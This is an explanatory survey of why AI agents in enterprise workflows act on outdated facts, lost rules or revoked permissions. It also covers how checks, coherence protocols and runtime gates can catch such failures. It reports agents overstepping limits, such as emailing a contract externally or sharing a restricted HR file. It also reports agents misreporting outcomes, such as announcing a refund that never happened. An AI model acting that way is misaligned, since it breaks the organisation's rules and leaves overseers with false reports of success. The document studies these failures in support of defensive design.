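# AI agents acting on outdated information or outside policy in enterprise workflows

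## What it means for an agent to act on stale context or outside policy

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, pay claims, change bookings, edit records and send messages. An agent can finish a task and report success even though a fact it relied on has changed, a new rule has replaced the one it followed, or its permission to act has expired.

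Stale context is information in the text available to an agent that was true or in force when it was added but no longer is. A policy-boundary violation is an action that an organisation's rules forbid, or that skips a step or approval they require, whether or not the task succeeds. The two often occur together, but each also occurs alone.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or issue a refund itself. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model can only request an action, such as reading a particular file. This request is known as a tool call. A surrounding program, called the harness, executes it and returns the result to the model as another message. That is why Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools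 in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool call or a final message. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not that message is true.

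A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous prompt, unchanged, so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. When a setting such as the approval mode changes partway through, Codex appends a message about the change where possible, rather than editing the earlier text. The contents of a file that the agent read at step 3 can therefore still be in the context at step 40, even if the file has since changed.

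Every model has a maximum input size. Before the agent reaches it, the harness replaces the long history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from that. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls compaction "lossy by design", and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that only later turn out to matter. An agent can therefore keep working from text that should have been removed, and can also lose text it still needs.

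### A stale observation, worked through

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives a small demonstration using an online shop that ships an order free once its total reaches a threshold set in a configuration file. An agent maintaining the shop's code reads the file, and the harness adds the threshold, 100, to the agent's context. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no. It correctly judges that 60 is below 100, but the threshold in its context is out of date and the order should ship free.

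Their formal definition needs only a little notation. Let R be the source (here the file), readᵢ(R) the content that a read of R returns at step i, oᵢ the observation that this read leaves behind, and Cⱼ the agent's context at step j. Then

stale(oᵢ, j) if and only if oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

An observation oᵢ is stale at step j if it is still in the context but differs from readⱼ(R), the value that reading the source R at step j would return. In the shop example, oᵢ is 100 and readⱼ(R) is 50.

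Context is stale if its source has changed since the agent read it, even if that was two seconds ago. A number the agent read last week is still current if nobody has changed the file. The model can't detect staleness by rereading its context more carefully, because the context doesn't show what a new read would return. Either the source has to be checked again, or it has to send a notification when it changes.

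The definition also leaves out conclusions the agent draws from tool results. If the agent writes "orders under 100 pay for shipping" into a plan, that conclusion can remain there after the observation behind it has been removed or corrected. Concord, the repair system that Liu and colleagues propose, does not revise such plans or summaries.

Stale context does not always cause errors. Liu and colleagues use the term "stale-observation failure" only when the agent treats an old observation as current and produces something that contradicts the source. If the shop's agent has the old figure of 100 in its context instead of the current 50, it makes mistakes only on orders from 50 up to just under 100. It handles orders of 30 and 120 correctly, so a spot check could easily miss the problem. The same problem can occur wherever a tool returns a snapshot of something that other people can change,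 such as a customer database, a ticket queue or a shared document.

### Five cases

Real policy is more varied than the shop's single rule with one number in it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions approval workflows, data-retention policies, usage quotas, legal regulations such as the GDPR, and role-based access, which limits an agent acting for an employee to that employee's permissions. Some of these rules are in the agent's instructions, some are in documents it looks up, and some are only in other software. Research on agents treats five situations differently, depending on what has changed and whether the agent ever had that information.

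The simplest case is an outdated fact. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example from accounts payable in which someone approves payment of an invoice and the company later blocks the vendor. The vendor's status has changed since the approval, although the amount and invoice number have not.

When a rule has been replaced, the policy itself is out of date. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a test set built on customer support, covers four kinds of change: a new value or owner (responsibility for leaked access keys moves to the security team), a rule for a situation that had none (children flying alone), a withdrawn clause (a bonus on travel credit ends) and a renamed label. It also separates "stale rules", which were once in force, from "trap rules", which are drafts and never were. An agent that follows a draft is mistaken about whether the rule ever had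 authority, rather than about whether it is still current.

The formal definition can miss rules that have been replaced. If a company's document store still serves the old policy page, rereading it returns the same text, so the observation is not stale by the test above. Rereading helps only when the source is current. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an identity-check deployment where the outdated copy was in the store itself.

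A rule can also drop out of an agent's context while it is still in force. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, describes an assistant under a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. Early in the session, the assistant refuses to send a contract to an external lawyer. The harness then compacts the history into a summary that keeps the state of the task but omits the rule, and on the next request the assistant sends the contract. Chen tested seven models and found that none broke a rule that was in full view, but after a single compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. Rules survived when they were in the system message, the block of instructions that some harnesses protect from summarising. Telling the summariser to keep the rules does not reliably prevent their loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries omitted rules even though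 the prompt included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints. Each later summary drew on the one before, so the missing rules were not restored.

Permissions and approvals lapse too. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release under a single approval, which its owner then revokes. The release files, target and specification stay the same, so a check that the files are unchanged passes, and the service installs the release and reports success. Expiry dates catch only some of these lapses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an access token may not have expired even though the task it was meant for is complete.

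Finally, the agent may never have received the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is a headcount-planning document, restricted to HR and management, that HR had stored there temporarily, and nothing in the file listing indicates this. Nobody is attacking the system, and the user may well be authorized to use the sharing tool, so this is neither a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads) nor an ordinary access failure. Across 60 risky cases of this sort, each of five models committed between 54 and 59 violations. The models were instructed to be proactive and not to ask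 unnecessary questions, which probably raised those figures.

In the category Wu and Gong call "temporal validity", an agent writes to a lawyer whose engagement has ended. Although this resembles staleness, the agent's context is incomplete rather than out of date, because it never included the lawyer's status.

| Case | Is something in the context stale? | Does the action break policy? |
|---|---|---|
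| Outdated fact | Yes | Only if a rule depends on that fact |
| Replaced rule | Yes, if the old text entered before the change; otherwise the document store is out of date | Yes, where the new rule forbids the action or adds a step |
| Rule lost from context | No, the rule is in force but absent | Yes, whenever the action falls under the rule |
| Lapsed permission or approval | Yes, the agent's record of the approval | Yes, unless another live approval covers the same action |
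| Fact the agent never saw | No | Yes, by definition |

Stale information leads to a violation when a rule or approval depends on what has changed. Whoever approved the blocked vendor's invoice assumed the vendor was in good standing, so the change of status also voids the approval, and an agent that relies on it to pay acts without authority. A lost rule or an unseen fact leads to the same kind of violation even when nothing in the context is stale. Refreshing every observation in the context would have stopped the invoice payment but would not have helped with the contract or the reference sheet.

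### Stale but permitted, current but forbidden

In the shop example, suppose the free-shipping threshold is now 50 but the agent still has it as 100. If a customer places an order of 120, the agent ships it free, as current policy requires, even though its context is stale. The same can happen with approvals. If an owner revokes one approval for a change while a second, independent approval for that change remains live, Santos-Grueiro counts the change as authorised, whatever the agent believed about the first approval.

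Santos-Grueiro also gives the reverse example, in which an agent with a current approval to update ticket 42 updates ticket 99 instead. Everything in the agent's context is up to date, since neither ticket has changed since the approval was given and nobody has revoked anything. The action is still forbidden because the approval named a different ticket. A freshness check would allow this update but stop the harmless order of 120.

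### Why ordinary monitoring records nothing

Companies usually monitor automated systems by error rates, uptime and the share of tasks completed. The episode in the shop would look good on all three measures, because the file read succeeded and returned a valid number, the service stayed up, and the user got an answer.

A silent failure is a wrong or forbidden action that raises no error and that the agent reports as success. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the term differently, for a run that misses its goal without an error or crash. They note that such runs produce no exception, error code or spike in response time. Their definition excludes the revoked release, which did reach its goal, but includes many runs where the agent merely gave up. Replaying the runs could identify a step that put the goal out of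 reach in only 66 of the 596 failures in their data. We can therefore learn rather little about harmful actions from detection results based on such data.

Mohammadi and colleagues call task completion the predominant measure in agent testing. A test that judges completion by the agent's closing message will count a task as complete even when the agent is wrong about having finished it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) quotes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. In simulated airline and retail work, almost half of all failed runs involved false claims of this kind. In a telecom setting, where a simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the share was 3%. The settings also differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the idea that such claims persist when nobody else checks the outcome.

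Checking the final state of the database would expose the missing refund, but it can still miss a broken procedure. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who reviewed runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of them, such as an agent skipping a policy check but still reaching the right final state.

An agent can't be relied on as a second check on the information it receives. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents missed wrong content in 41% of trials when it arrived without an error message, and their detection rate was 32 percentage points lower than for faults that came with one. A stale threshold gives even less sign of error, since it was correct when it arrived. People do find silent failures, though slowly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 of them in one production system, of several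 kinds and not only stale or forbidden actions. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the output found about 70% of them, and unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) caught almost none.

Most of the evidence on how often agents act on stale context or outside policy comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers change a fact, a rule or a permission during a task and compare the agent's action with a known right answer. Reports from deployed systems are fewer and harder to check. Theory, much of it from computer security, covers when an earlier check can still justify a later action.

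## Theory of why an earlier check may not cover a later action

The payment to the blocked vendor and the release under a revoked approval are examples of a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure, a type of bug that computer security researchers have studied for decades. A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. The time between the check and the action is called the check-to-use gap.

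### The check-to-use gap

In the textbook case, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one between these two steps, the program writes to the protected file on the attacker's behalf. Both steps work as designed, but the program is vulnerable because someone else can act between them.

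*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reviews the classic defences. An atomic operation combines the check and the use in one uninterruptible step. A lock stops anyone else from changing the resource until the program has finished with it. Reducing the program's privileges limits what an attacker can gain by swapping the resource between the check and the use. These defences assume deterministic code with fixed interfaces and a well-defined path of execution. For example, a programmer who knows that the check on line 40 protects the write on line 43 can put both under one lock.

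A colleague who edits a record between an agent's check and its action causes the same failure as an attacker would, and in enterprise work that is probably the more common cause.

### A language model between check and use

An agent widens the gap between a check and the call that relies on it because the model has to process the check's result before it requests the next call. In a simulated Slack workspace, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.70 seconds. Merging the two calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds.

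The longer the gap between a check and the later action, the more likely it is that the checked information has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer record changes at random moments, once a day on average. If λ is the rate of change and g is the length of the gap, the chance of at least one change during the gap is 1 − e^(−λg). That is about 1 in 43,000 for a two-second gap and about 4% for a one-hour gap, which could occur while an agent waits for an approval.

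The order of steps is also unplanned, because the model picks each tool call based on the request and earlier results. There may therefore be no fixed pair of lines of code to lock. Lilienthal and Hong tried to find risky pairs of tools automatically from the tools' descriptions, but their monitor caught only 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences in their test set, TOCTOU-Bench. Locking every record the agent reads would prevent changes before it acts, but other people could not edit those records while the model was working.

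Finally, since old tool results stay in the context, a single check can serve several later actions, each with its own gap.

### Versions and invalidation: the analogy with caches

Each core of a modern processor has a cache, a small, fast store of values copied from main memory. When one core writes a new value, any copies of the old value in other caches become out of date. Cache coherence guarantees that every read returns the most recent write and that all cores see the writes to a location in the same order.

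*Token Coherence* (2026) applies a standard coherence protocol, MESI, to agents that share documents. MESI labels each copy as modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. A processor core with an invalid copy must fetch the value again before using it. For agents, a central store keeps the current version of each document and sends invalidation messages to agents that hold copies.

Concord, a repair system built by Liu and colleagues, does something similar inside the context. It records the source and version of each tool result and, for a file, the lines the agent read. When the source changes, Concord finds every result that came from it, including those in other agents' contexts, and checks whether the edit overlaps those lines. It can then update the old text, attach a warning, leave it out of later prompts or make the agent reread the source.

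The analogy to processor hardware is weakest in how invalidations originate. The hardware handles every write to memory, whereas a harness receives notice of a change only if some component reports it. Concord's prototype monitors the tool that agents use to edit files. It would need a hook in the file system to detect edits that a person makes in another program. A remote database might send notifications, or the harness might have to poll it, in which case a change could go undetected for as long as the interval between polls.

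Propagating changes also adds network traffic and delay. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) compares announcing every change to every agent with asking the owner of each relevant fact just before an action. Announcement traffic grows with the number of changes and agents, while the traffic from asking grows with the number of facts the action depends on. The paper replays five-agent workflows over recorded mobile-network delays while raising the update rate 64-fold. The delay per action rose from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds with announcements but stayed between 143 and 237 with asking. Announcing caused less delay only up to about one change per action. Asking just before an action still leaves a small gap, since the fact can change after the owner replies.

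### Validation at commit: the analogy with databases

Databases offer another approach, called optimistic concurrency control. A transaction reads data without locking it and works out its changes. Just before the transaction commits, the database checks whether any of that data has changed. If it has, the database rejects the transaction, which can start again. This suits agents well because nobody has to wait for a lock while the model works.

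A common implementation gives each record a version number and allows a write only if that number has not changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot it read at version 17. Promotion is still safe if an audit note moves the record to version 18, but not if a failed validation does. A version check blocks promotion in both cases. A condition check, which tests directly whether the snapshot is valid and eligible, blocks it only after the failed validation.

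Zheng and colleagues ran sixteen such operations on a PostgreSQL database. Where the intervening change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of actions and the condition check blocked none. But the condition check let through all five hazards that its rules did not mention, such as an approval expiring after the agent read it. The version check stopped three of these and missed the two in which the change was in a different table. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% is not an estimate of what a company would see.

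The reliability of a version check also depends on where the expected version number comes from. When the model copied the number into its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. Some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the record's new version. No unsafe writes got through when the check used the number the software had recorded at the time of the read.

The larger difficulty is that the information an agent relies on is rarely all in one database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) considers a purchasing agent that relies on stock levels, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The certificate file can remain unchanged after its issuer has withdrawn the certificate, so a check has to establish both that the file is the same and that the certificate is still in force. He and Yu prove that the core of their commit check reduces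 to ordinary database validation when the policy and every dependency are protected local records and authorisation needs no outside check.

Checking facts one at a time can miss a violation that several changes cause together. Suppose an agent orders 60 units when the company has 20 outstanding and a cap of 100. If only the outstanding orders change, rising to 35, the total is 95 and the order is still allowed. If only the cap changes, falling to 80, the total is 80 and the order is also allowed. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80. This adapts an example from He and Yu, in which outstanding orders rise to 45, enough to exceed the cap of 100 even if the cap stays the same.

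Santos-Grueiro describes a related error with approvals. An owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, the owner gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it. Approval 3 remains live. A check that tests separately for a live approval and for an approval naming the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. The check has to require that a single approval meet both conditions.

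Ordinary validation can also skip steps that only read data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a case in which one agent writes a ticket, a second reads it and passes a decision to the next agent, and the first then rewrites the ticket. The database setting under test validated only writes. The second agent only read the ticket, so its outdated decision reached the next agent without a check.

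### Plans that outlive a correction

Both analogies mainly concern the current value of a fact, and correcting a fact leaves the plans and summaries derived from it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues describe a planner that writes a shipping plan based on requirement 3. The customer then cancels, which creates requirement 4. Another agent retrieves the requirement and the plan, and ships the order. It has the latest version of each, but the plan is still based on requirement 3.

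For each fact x that the action depends on, let F(x) be the version from which the plan was made, C(x) the version the acting agent has, and H(x) the owner's current version. The agent's information is current if

C(x) = H(x) for every x,

and the plan is current if

F(x) = H(x) for every x.

In the shipping example, F is 3, while C and H are both 4. Refreshing the agent's memory changes C but not F, so refreshing it will never reveal the problem.

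Commit-time validation could catch a changed requirement if the validator has a record of the inputs behind the plan. Chen and colleagues tested an existing validator that logs what each agent reads during a session. When the same session made the plan and acted on it, the validator detected all 30 changes. When one agent inherited the plan from another, it detected none, because the acting agent had never read the old requirement. The same validator detected all 30 once it was given the versions of the inputs behind the inherited plan.

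Under their remedy, the system attaches that record to the plan and checks it before acting. But application code has to declare the inputs, and any undeclared input goes unchecked. Listing the inputs would be harder for a free-form summary that a model has written from forty earlier messages.

### What a revocation removes

Approvals and permissions need separate treatment, because withdrawing one does not always remove the authority to act. Santos-Grueiro formalises this. Let J range over the available justifications for an action, each made up of an approval and the facts it depends on. Let d be the moment when the agent prepares the action and c the moment when it takes effect. The agent has lost its authority in between if

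some J is valid at d, and no J is valid at c.

Whether any justification survives a revocation depends on which approvals rest on which others.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions isn't enough to determine which permissions will remain after a grant is revoked. In its example, an organisation grants an export right to Agent 1, which passes it on to Agent 2. In a second version, the organisation also grants the right directly to Agent 2. The agents' current permissions are the same in both versions. If the organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 loses the right in the first version but keeps it in the second.

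The paper defines the residual authorization state of a history as the set of future sequences of grants, revocations and uses that would be valid after it. Two histories can share a record only if these sets are identical. To count distinct sets, the paper considers an owner and N recipients in a line, each passing the right to the next, so that everyone has access. Any combination of the N(N − 1)/2 direct grants that skip people in the line can be added without changing who can reach whom through grants. Each added grant can matter later, because if every other grant to its recipient is revoked, the recipient keeps access only if that grant exists. At least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories therefore give the same access now but allow different futures. For ten recipients, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion.

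Recording who granted access, as well as who has it, takes little storage. For one right and ten recipients, a list of who has access takes about 10 bits, and a full record of direct grants takes about 100. The list would be enough if nobody could ever revoke access. When access can be revoked, problems arise if a summary or a cached permission table keeps who may do what but drops who granted it. Limiting each recipient to one grantor shrinks the record but rules out backup grants. The proofs cover yes-or-no rights with authenticated grants, where the same right governs both use and delegation.

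### Work already delegated or queued

Even a correct decision about who has lost authority may come too late for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a job that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. An administrator cancels the job, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. These observations are accurate, but none of them concerns the queue, where a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

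Shutting down the remote worker might also be wrong. If it serves two independent authorisations, A and B, and only A has ended, stopping it would interrupt valid work under B. But leaving it running might let a job created under A continue as though B had authorised it. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets that job continue only after an explicit switch to a justification that doesn't depend on A.

To certify that authorisation A can cause no further effects, the protocol stops new grants under A and has each provider refuse later actions that rely on it. It then accounts for messages in transit, because two providers can both correctly report empty queues while a message travels between them. In constructed tests, an already scheduled effect still went through after cancellation alone, and after the authorisation was ended without a barrier at the provider. The provider refused the effect when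 the authorisation was ended and the barrier was in place.

The protocol can also return "indeterminate". If an outside service offers no way to query a job, block it, expire it or confirm that it has ended, no certificate is possible. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the service may be silent whether the job has finished or is still pending.

### Time limits and use limits

Many systems let copies of a permission expire instead of tracking each one. An access token is in effect a cached permission, so its holder may be able to keep using it until it expires, even after the issuer revokes the permission. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares this with cache coherence and calculates how many calls an agent could make after revocation. If the agent makes v calls per minute and the token lasts T minutes, it could make up to v × T calls. Limiting the token to n uses caps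 the number at n, however fast the agent works.

For example, an agent that makes 100 calls a minute could make up to 1,500 calls after revocation under a 15-minute limit, but at most 50 under a 50-use limit. If the agent became ten times faster, the first figure would rise to 15,000 and the second would stay at 50.

The use limit allows an agent at most n calls after a revocation. If the agent has used k of its n calls when the revocation happens, it has n − k left, and then it must ask for a new token, which the issuer refuses.

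For a slow agent, the time limit can be stricter than the use limit. At one call a minute, the 15-minute limit allows 15 further calls, while the 50-use limit allows 50 over 50 minutes. A token with both limits allows at most the smaller of n and v × T further calls.

Parakhin's simulations show the same dependence on speed. With one agent making 100 calls per unit of simulated time, a time limit of 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls and a 50-use limit allowed 50. Broadcasting the revocation, with a network delay of 5 units, allowed 500. These figures match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real deployments. In a simulated bank with slower agents, the time limit allowed an average of 29.9 unauthorised calls and the use limit allowed an average of 32.3.

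The bound applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50 uses each could make 500 calls. It also limits only the number of calls, regardless of the harm each one does, so all 50 of an agent's calls could be payments. Revoking a credential does not remove data the agent has already read, so 50 customer records could remain in its context after it loses access to the database.

### Two situations that look identical

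A general proof applies to several of these failures. Let V(s) be everything a checker can observe about a situation s. Suppose two situations, s₁ and s₂, have V(s₁) = V(s₂), but the proposed action complies with policy only in s₁. A checker whose decision depends only on V must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in s₂ if it allows the action and wrong in s₁ if it blocks the action.

Randomising does not help. If the checker allows the action with probability p, its chance of error is 1 − p in s₁ and p in s₂. These add up to 1 for any p, so its accuracy is exactly one half when the two situations are equally likely. A checker can seem much more accurate when violations are rare. If only 1% of such cases are violations, a checker that allows everything is right 99% of the time but misses every violation.

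He and Yu use this argument to show that a commit check guarantees nothing about a dependency its rules omit. Wu and Gong's example of an onboarding folder has the same structure, because the file listing would be identical if the restricted sheet were an ordinary handout.

Choi and colleagues built 32 pairs of histories that called for opposite decisions but had identical short summaries. Working from the summaries, GPT-5.6 answered 32 of 64 cases correctly and never got both cases in a pair right. With the full histories, it answered 62 correctly and got both cases right in 30 of the 32 pairs. The model could evidently do the reasoning, but the summaries left out the information it needed to decide.

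The proof still applies if a more capable model thinks longer about the same view, V, but the model can overcome this limit by looking something up, because that changes V. The argument therefore concerns which records a checker can query, not how well a model will use them.

### What a runtime check can enforce

Suppose a gate can see everything it needs and checks each action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds that the policies such a gate can enforce without ever blocking a compliant sequence of actions are safety properties, meaning policies for which every violation becomes certain at some definite step. The gate must also be able to recognise that step from the information it stores. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient qualifies if the gate keeps running totals and has a trusted clock. So does a rule to send nothing after the user withdraws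 access.

A gate that must allow or block an irreversible action before it happens can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment risks sending money that is never confirmed, and blocking it risks stopping a sequence that would have complied. A system that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. A company without such a system could adopt a different rule that requires confirmation before payment.

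The result assumes that the gate receives correct facts. Those facts must also stay correct until the action takes effect, or the check-to-use gap reappears between the gate and the database. He and Yu describe several ways to ensure this. The system can keep the fact in the same transaction as the write, obtain a reservation from whoever controls the fact, or include the outside service in a joint commit. It can also rely on a guaranteed period of validity, but only with a proven limit on how long the commit takes. A state-bound approval, which lapses when a fact behind it changes, needs one of these arrangements when it is used.

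Putting the check inside the write is not always enough either. Zheng and colleagues had one process delete a file record while another was adding a reference to it. A deletion command that checked for references still went wrong in all 100 overlapping trials, because it read the database as it was before the new reference became visible. It went wrong in none of the trials where both processes had to take a lock before checking.

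Some rules also require judgement. No database field records whether an email contains personal information, for example, so a gate may rely on a judge, typically another language model. The judge can miss violations or block compliant actions. The information it has determines the best possible trade-off between these errors, and Ray notes that combining several judges with the same information can't improve on it.

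Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a check misses each forbidden proposal independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss in H forbidden proposals is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 1% miss rate and 50 forbidden proposals, this chance is about 40%.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. He set each judge's threshold with a statistical procedure designed to keep the miss rate below a target. At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked every instruction, mostly because the sample had too few violations. The procedure needs at least 19 to certify 5%, and each half of the data had only 17 or 18. At a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant instructions. The test used bare instructions instead of tool calls in context, so a judge with more context might do better.

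Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Two agents might behave identically without a gate but respond differently to a block, with one stopping and the other trying a different forbidden action. This difference wouldn't appear in logs from ungated runs. Ray reran an agent under attack with and without gates. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

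### Why none of this gives a rate

A proof that a failure is possible does not show how often it happens. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple design in which software reads a record, checks it and then writes in a separate step. When they forced changes between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, though that figure depended largely on how many harmful changes they chose to include. When changes arrived at random times, the same design produced unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts.

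How often an earlier check fails to cover a later action in a real company depends on three things that have to be measured: how often the relevant facts, rules and permissions change, how long agents wait before acting, and how often the old value would lead to a different action than the current value would.

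## Experiments on agents that hold outdated facts

Controlled experiments can measure how often an agent relies on an old value after the correct one has changed. The researcher chooses what changes and when, so the correct answer is known. The old value may be in a tool result, earlier in the conversation, or in a memory store that persists between sessions. After a file changes, the agent's context often lacks the new value. In conversations and memory stores, the agent usually has both values and has to use the right one.

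### Files that change after the agent reads them

ConcordBench is a 40-task test that Liu and colleagues built for Concord, their system for repairing stale context. For each task, the researchers take a question from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that need facts from several documents, and put the documents in a folder. Before the run, they alter at least one fact that the answer depends on, such as a date or a name. Once the agent has read the altered sentence, the test software restores the original. The agent's context then contains a value no longer in the file, and only an answer that matches the restored file counts as correct.

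The agent could search and read files but could not run code. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each model answered correctly.

| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Forced comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair by Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
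| Control: no altered facts | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert was a single line in the next tool result. It named the file but did not include the new text. GLM 5.2 reread a file after the alert in 18 tasks and got 17 of them right. It got 6 of the other 22 right. The agent decided whether to reread, so part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks.

In the forced comparison, the software did not accept an answer until the agent had viewed the old and new lines side by side. This helped more than an alert but used many more tokens (the word fragments that models process). GLM 5.2 used about 663,000 tokens, compared with 220,000 in the control, and still got nine tasks wrong even though the correct text was in its context.

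Concord works in three steps: registration, invalidation and reconciliation. At registration, it links each tool result to its source and records where the result sits in the conversation, so that it can later repair that passage. Any edit to a file changes its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the changed hash triggers invalidation.

During reconciliation, Concord overwrites the old text in place if the edit is small, for instance if it replaces no more than about a fifth of a passage's tokens. If the edit is larger, Concord removes the passage from later prompts and requires the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 used about 390,000 tokens with Concord, slightly fewer than with no signal.

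The perfect scores depend on Concord detecting every change, but the prototype detects only changes made with one editing tool. Large rewrites, results that combine several sources, and repeated updates can force extra rereading. The test also ends when the agent answers a question, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent has already written a plan or sent a message based on the old value.

### Changes between one action and the next

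TOCTOU-Bench, by Lilienthal and Hong, covers the shorter gap between two consecutive tool calls. Its 66 tasks come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. The researchers labelled 56 of them as vulnerable because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. The labels identify where a change could cause an error, but do not measure how often agents made errors after a change.

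The researchers tried three mitigations with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so specific that they left little choice of tools. The monitor for risky pairs of tools, which did not take the user's request into account, caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Merging two calls into one tool shortened the gap between them by about 95%.

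With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. The paper's main text does not explain why only 12% of executed runs contained a vulnerable sequence when 55 of the 66 plans did.

Agents that work through a web browser have the same problem, because a page can change while the model is deciding what to do. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages where the layout moved, a displayed value changed or a time-limited step expired. All ten failed on at least one type of change. For example, an agent told to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less might see a price of $500, which then rises to $700 before the agent clicks. Agents that select page elements by identity, instead of by screen position, often coped with layout changes, but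 this doesn't help when only the price changes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues suggest checking for page changes immediately before each action and stopping if there are any. The page can still change in the roughly tenth of a second between the check and the action.

### Conversations that contain both the old and the new value

When a user corrects a fact partway through a conversation, both the old and new values remain in the context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, study this situation with a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), which separates two kinds of error. Suppose a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean and also mentions liking jazz. If a model asked for the current meal preference answers "gluten-free", it has given an old value of the right variable, which Guo and colleagues call stale binding. If it answers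 "jazz", it has confused two variables. Deleting superseded values would prevent stale binding but not confusion between variables.

In the simplest test, the text reassigns one variable repeatedly, with unrelated lines keeping the length constant. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave 333 wrong answers, of which 331 were old values of the right variable. The same model was almost perfect on equally long texts without reassignments, so length was not the main cause of its errors.

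Newer reasoning models mostly handle explicit updates. When a record had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 cases, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Another test used 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios, written for the study, in which the best purchase or booking depended on several revised constraints. Four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. All their other responses were incomplete or in an invalid format, so none was a readable wrong decision.

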